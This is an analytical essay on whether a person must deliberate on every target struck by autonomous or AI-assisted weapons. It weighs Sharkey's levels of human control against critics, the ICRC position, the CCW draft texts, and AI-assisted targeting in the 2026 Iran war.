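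### A hundred suggested targets

How much human review helps depends on the reviewer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program suggests 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 7 of the mistakes and lets 3 wrong attacks through. A reviewer who mostly trusts the program catches 2 and lets 8 through, which is only slightly better than the 10 that would go through with no reviewer.

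If the careful reviewer also refuses 30 of the 90 correct targets, she prevents 5 more wrong attacks than the trusting reviewer but stops 30 lawful ones. Whether that is better overall depends on what the 30 targets would go on to do and who would have died in the 5 attacks.

If better software gets only 1 target in 100 wrong, fewer than one wrong attack per 100 suggestions gets through, even if the trusting reviewer still catches only a fifth of the errors. That is fewer than the careful reviewer lets through with the worse software. But the reviewer may catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. An army may also be tempted to use its new software to attack more targets, after American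 forces used AI to speed up targeting in the 2026 war against Iran. If it attacks ten times as many, it will be back to about 8 wrong attacks.

### Heller's objection

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare these weapons with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls anger and fear, and then acts as intended. Real people in combat suffer from biases, negative emotions and physical limits. Because sensors and AI keep improving, he thinks it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the law of war better than human soldiers do.

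Sharkey can accept most of Heller's psychology, since he relies on much the same research. But that psychology counts against treating Level 1 as an ideal, because a commander with plenty of time to think can still spend it collecting reasons to attack the truck she already suspected. Sharkey's evidence suggests that she will do better if she deliberates than if she glances at the screen. It doesn't show whether she will do better than a machine, which is the comparison Heller cares about.

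Heller's comparison has a gap of its own, because fear and exhaustion affect a soldier under fire much more than an operator in a quiet room with time to check, and Sharkey's conditions would move more decisions into that room. Heller is also making a forecast, which may well prove right about recognising tanks, where an error rate is easy to measure. That would not show that a machine can judge whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a goatherd.

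### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have compared Sharkey's five levels directly. Such a study would need trained operators, realistic video and the same targets for everyone. Some operators would find targets unaided, some would choose from a list, some would decide whether to approve a single suggested target, and some would have a short time to veto an attack. The experimenters would count wrong attacks and missed lawful targets at each level, using Level 5, which has no operator, as the baseline.

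Researchers should also vary the time at Level 3, giving some operators fifteen seconds and others an hour with a camera they can move. If the hour removed most of the bias, Sharkey's tolerant verdict of March 2014 would look right. If operators still followed bad suggestions after an hour, that would support his stricter verdict of 2018, which the Tomahawk study doesn't support.

Omission errors need testing as well. Kahn and colleagues could not measure them, because participants could correct an answer only when advice appeared. An experimenter could leave a school unmarked on the map and see who notices it.

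Proportionality would be the hardest part to test. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, so researchers can mark an operator's identification right or wrong. But reasonable commanders may disagree about how many civilian deaths would be excessive, so it is difficult to say when an operator has followed bad advice.

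## Must a person deliberate on every target? The argument and its critics

Evidence that hurried people approve bad targets does not by itself show that an army must put a person in front of every target. Sharkey also needs some claims about the law and about machines. He does not number them, but his case comes down to four:

1. The law of war requires someone to judge each target close to the time of the attack.
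2. Only people can make that judgement.
3. Limits that people set before launch, such as a map area or a list of vehicle types, cannot replace it.
4. The same standard should apply to every weapon.

Anyone who accepts all four must reject every weapon that picks its own targets, even one that hunts only enemy submarines in mid-ocean.

### Does the law require a judgement about each target?

The rule of precaution partly supports Sharkey's argument. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), orders given in advance are not enough to satisfy the rule, because the facts can change. A civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target while it carries them to the front, but not after it returns to its normal route.

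Commanders have long attacked targets they have not looked at. Gunners shell a wood where they know a tank company is hiding without seeing a single tank, and engineers lay anti-tank mines and leave. Nathan Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, objects in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that a demand for direct control over each attack would also be an objection to mines, long-range artillery and missiles that guide themselves after launch. He adds that "attack" in law can mean a whole operation rather than each strike within it. On that reading, a commander who has judged a barrage as a whole need not also judge each strike in it.

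The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this and takes a middle position. It counts each occasion when an autonomous weapon selects and hits something as a separate attack, but treats that attack as starting when a person activates the weapon. The legal judgement must therefore come before activation and cover every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. A commander who releases a munition over a valley for six hours must be satisfied beforehand that it would be lawful to strike anything that might drive through and trigger it. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits.

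This is a heavy duty, but it differs from the one Sharkey describes. A commander could meet it for a weapon operating for an hour over an empty stretch of sea without thinking about any particular ship. The law requires human judgement that covers each target, but not a separate judgement about each one, so Sharkey's claim goes too far as a reading of present law.

Sharkey has a better case if he is proposing a new rule, and the history of mines gives him some support. States restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, with requirements for fencing and monitoring. Most decided that these rules still did not protect civilians, and in 1997 they agreed to ban mines that a person sets off. But they did not ban anti-vehicle mines, so the precedent is much stronger for weapons that attack people than for those that attack tanks.

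### Can only people judge?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued early in the debate that machines might come to obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers have a poor record, partly because of fear and anger, which robots do not feel. Programmers can also make a robot hold its fire in situations where a frightened soldier would shoot. But Arkin acknowledged "daunting problems", including the need for software that is better than people at telling targets apart. Heller's objection is similar.

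Sharkey once had the easy answer that computers could not reason in the way the law requires. His 2014 table put deliberative reasoning on the human side, along with inductive reasoning, which draws general conclusions from particular cases. That table is now out of date, because AI can write proofs that require deliberation. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026), describes how in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s.

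AI has also improved at more ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) and reported 2.5% for the best agent. Anthropic reported 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Sharkey can no longer base any of his argument on the idea that machines cannot deliberate.

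Part of his claim still holds. A mathematician can check a proof from what is on the page, but a video of a farmyard at dusk may not contain the fact that matters, and better reasoning will not supply it. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and another about to shoulder one and fire. The two movements may look much the same to a sensor. A weapon may also have to rely on a small on-board computer if the enemy jams its link to a larger one.

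AI models have a mixed record on doubt. Sharkey objected that fast human thinking suppresses doubt, and some of the best AI models have the same fault. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%, so developers can evidently reduce this guessing, though neither figure comes from a test of targeting.

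Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that machines and people make different mistakes, so a person can be a useful check without being better on average. Researchers have tricked image-recognition programs into taking a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle, mistakes no sentry would make. Those programs are old now, but machines still make different mistakes from people, and a person who checks a machine can catch errors that a second copy would repeat. They call this the role of a "fail-safe actor". It is a good reason to have a person there, provided the person really checks.

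Another argument concerns who is responsible for a wrongful attack. The CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally agreed in its *Rolling text* (2025) that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states and individuals, "not on machines". This does not establish Sharkey's claim that a person must deliberate on every target, because a court can hold a commander responsible for releasing a weapon without showing that the commander thought about each one. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the commander may plead that the machine made an error nobody could have foreseen, and a war crimes conviction requires intent or knowledge. A rule against weapons that their users cannot predict would address much of this problem.

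Rob Sparrow, a founder of ICRAC, has a moral objection that better software would not answer. He thinks that killing a person respectfully, even in war, requires somebody to decide that this person should die. Many people share this intuition, but it has little force against a weapon that shoots at unmanned radars. Gunners who shell a wood also kill soldiers without choosing which ones die.

### Limits set before launch

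Wood makes the most developed case that a weapon can be under meaningful human control with nobody watching it. He compares such a weapon to a thermostat. Someone who sets an office to 72°F controls the temperature all day, even though the thermostat switches the heating on and off by itself. He argues that control in war likewise depends on people writing the rules the weapon follows, whether or not they are present when it fires.

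Wood's main example is a weapon that finds tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible commander keeps it away from building sites, or sends it out at night when farmers aren't driving heavy machinery. The commander can also shorten its flight, give it a list of markings it must not attack, or require all its sensors to agree before it fires. Each limit rules out some of the ways the mission could go wrong. Wood says that if the commander wants every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed and the weapon does that, it has extended the commander's will.

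Here the commander has chosen a target class and a place and deliberated about both, but the weapon is still at Level 5 on Sharkey's scale.

Sharkey and Wood disagree partly about what "control" means. Wood says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of his gun and is using it criminally. By the same reasoning, a commander who sends the weapon knowing that it may hit a bulldozer is in control when it does. This is a reasonable way to decide whom to blame, but Sharkey wants control to protect the bulldozer driver, and a definition that reckless shooting can satisfy does not provide that protection. Wood accepts that control is not enough to make an attack permissible, so he can agree that the driver needs more protection, though he would seek it through tighter limits.

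Whether tighter limits are enough depends on how much can change between launch and strike. An enemy warship will still be a warship in an hour, but a truck that was carrying rifles may by then be carrying rakes. Even if the target stays lawful, its surroundings may change. Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that in that time the enemy could drive a mobile radar from open country to the street outside a hospital in a town. The radar would still be a military target, but the expected civilian harm from striking it would be much greater. An operator with a live picture might notice the hospital, whereas a limit set before launch would help only if it kept the weapon away from the town altogether.

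To address this problem, the ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that attack people, since a person's status can change within seconds, and any whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships, and only in places without civilians. The ICRC would also limit how long they operate, how far they range and how many strikes they make, and require supervision with a means of switching them off, or a self-destruct mechanism where necessary.

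Those restrictions would make most of what Sharkey fears from Level 5 illegal. A few cases would remain, such as a tank crew climbing out to surrender as the missile arrives. Sharkey would call that a reason to keep a person watching. But some missiles that people aim themselves carry the same risk, so it is a weak reason to treat the two kinds of weapon differently.

### What the CCW draft contains

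Diplomats have moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control", which Wood suspects some states found too political. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. Under the draft, states "should" ensure this by having a person in a responsible chain of command assess the legal obligations and having users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and that people can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself.

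None of these measures requires anyone to deliberate about a specific target. They are much closer to Wood's limits than to Sharkey's Level 1, and a weapon at Level 5 could meet them all. The draft does ask states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", which is about as close as it comes to Sharkey's psychological argument.

The group's chair circulated a new version in July 2026. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep its paragraph 36, which contained most of the same measures, and to ensure that "human" applied to both "judgment" and "control". Without that wording, a government could describe a software lock as control.

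The December text restricted the weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC understood as objects that are military by nature. The July draft dropped this safeguard. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objected to the change and to the lack of a ban on targeting people, but still thought the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Without the restriction, the draft would leave more to the commander's judgement before launch in the cases where the facts are most likely to change afterwards.

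In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the text called for human control without making clear that a weapon incapable of such control should be illegal. After the November conference, states do not know whether the instrument they are to draft will be binding.

### One standard or a list of exceptions

Sharkey tolerates some automatic missile defences, so he does not hold all weapons strictly to one standard. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a system for such exceptions. They slightly modify his five levels and would require every weapon to operate at Level 1 or 2 unless states have jointly agreed to an exception.

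Each exception would be an if-then rule based on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, a supervisor with a veto (Level 4) may be enough if the weapon only defends against unmanned objects, such as incoming shells, and operates in orderly surroundings. Level 3 may be enough for a target that planners chose in advance, if the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It may also be enough for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, because the operator can still see whether someone is wounded or surrendering. Swarming, long loitering and machine learning are reasons for stricter control. They would rule out Level 5 except where the time and area are so limited that the operator has plainly chosen the target.

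How much control a crew has over Britain's Brimstone missile depends on the version and how the crew uses it. If a crew fires several self-guided missiles at a particular line of tanks, and the missiles only decide which one hits which tank, Amoroso and Tamburrini regard the crew as having chosen the targets. The case is different if the crew draws a box on a map and the missile searches inside it. An early version could only find targets on its own, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let the crew pick the target with a laser.

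The Red Cross also treats different weapons differently, but it would allow any weapon the treaty does not forbid, within its limits on use. Amoroso and Tamburrini would ban every weapon except those the treaty allows. Their rule is safer for weapons that nobody has thought of yet, but it is harder to get states to accept, because a state that already owns autonomous weapons would have to ask its rivals for permission to keep using them.

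Sharkey could reply that exceptions tend to grow. The American directive that Amoroso and Tamburrini examined set different levels of control for different weapons, but senior officials could waive them. An exception agreed among states is at least harder for one government to stretch. I think the critics improve on Sharkey here, because they keep his strict standard for the cases he cares about most and explain the exceptions he already makes.

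### A thousand targets in a day

This debate may not matter in practice if armies lack the time to deliberate on every target. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, reportedly helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek, November 2026).

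If an army strikes 1,000 targets in a day, one officer working all 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. Deliberating for 30 minutes on each target would take 500 officer-hours, or 63 officers working eight-hour shifts. At four hours per target, the army would need 500 officers. These are not large numbers for a country that can hit that many targets in a day.

The calculation leaves out the cost of gathering information, and new pictures and the analysts to study them may be the main expense. More staff also can't help with a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. Planners can deliberate about bridges and bunkers weeks ahead and use the half hour to check for changes, but an army that follows Sharkey will sometimes have to let a moving target go. Sharkey would accept that, though a general whose troops are within the launcher's range may not.

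Maven is not an autonomous weapon if people approve the strikes, so the CCW draft would not cover it. The ICRC paper also leaves decision-support software aside. Sharkey's levels cover it, at Level 2 or 3 depending on what the operator sees. Wood, one of Sharkey's sharpest critics, is relaxed about the unsupervised tank-hunter but agrees with him that software of this kind is dangerous. He thinks that people who receive a machine's recommendation first may hand over their judgement to it and become "cogs in a machine", even though they make the final choice.

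The strike on a school in Minab is the obvious test case for this argument, but little about its cause is settled. Newsweek reports that the strike killed about 120 children. Press accounts citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, June 2026).

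The reported causes would have different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer could have deliberated for an hour and still approved the strike, unless someone looked at a recent picture of the building. If people ignored warnings, they had the evidence and failed to weigh it, which is the failure Sharkey's conditions are meant to prevent. If they trusted the software too much, it matters whether they had time to question it. No public finding establishes how long anyone spent on the target or what information they had.
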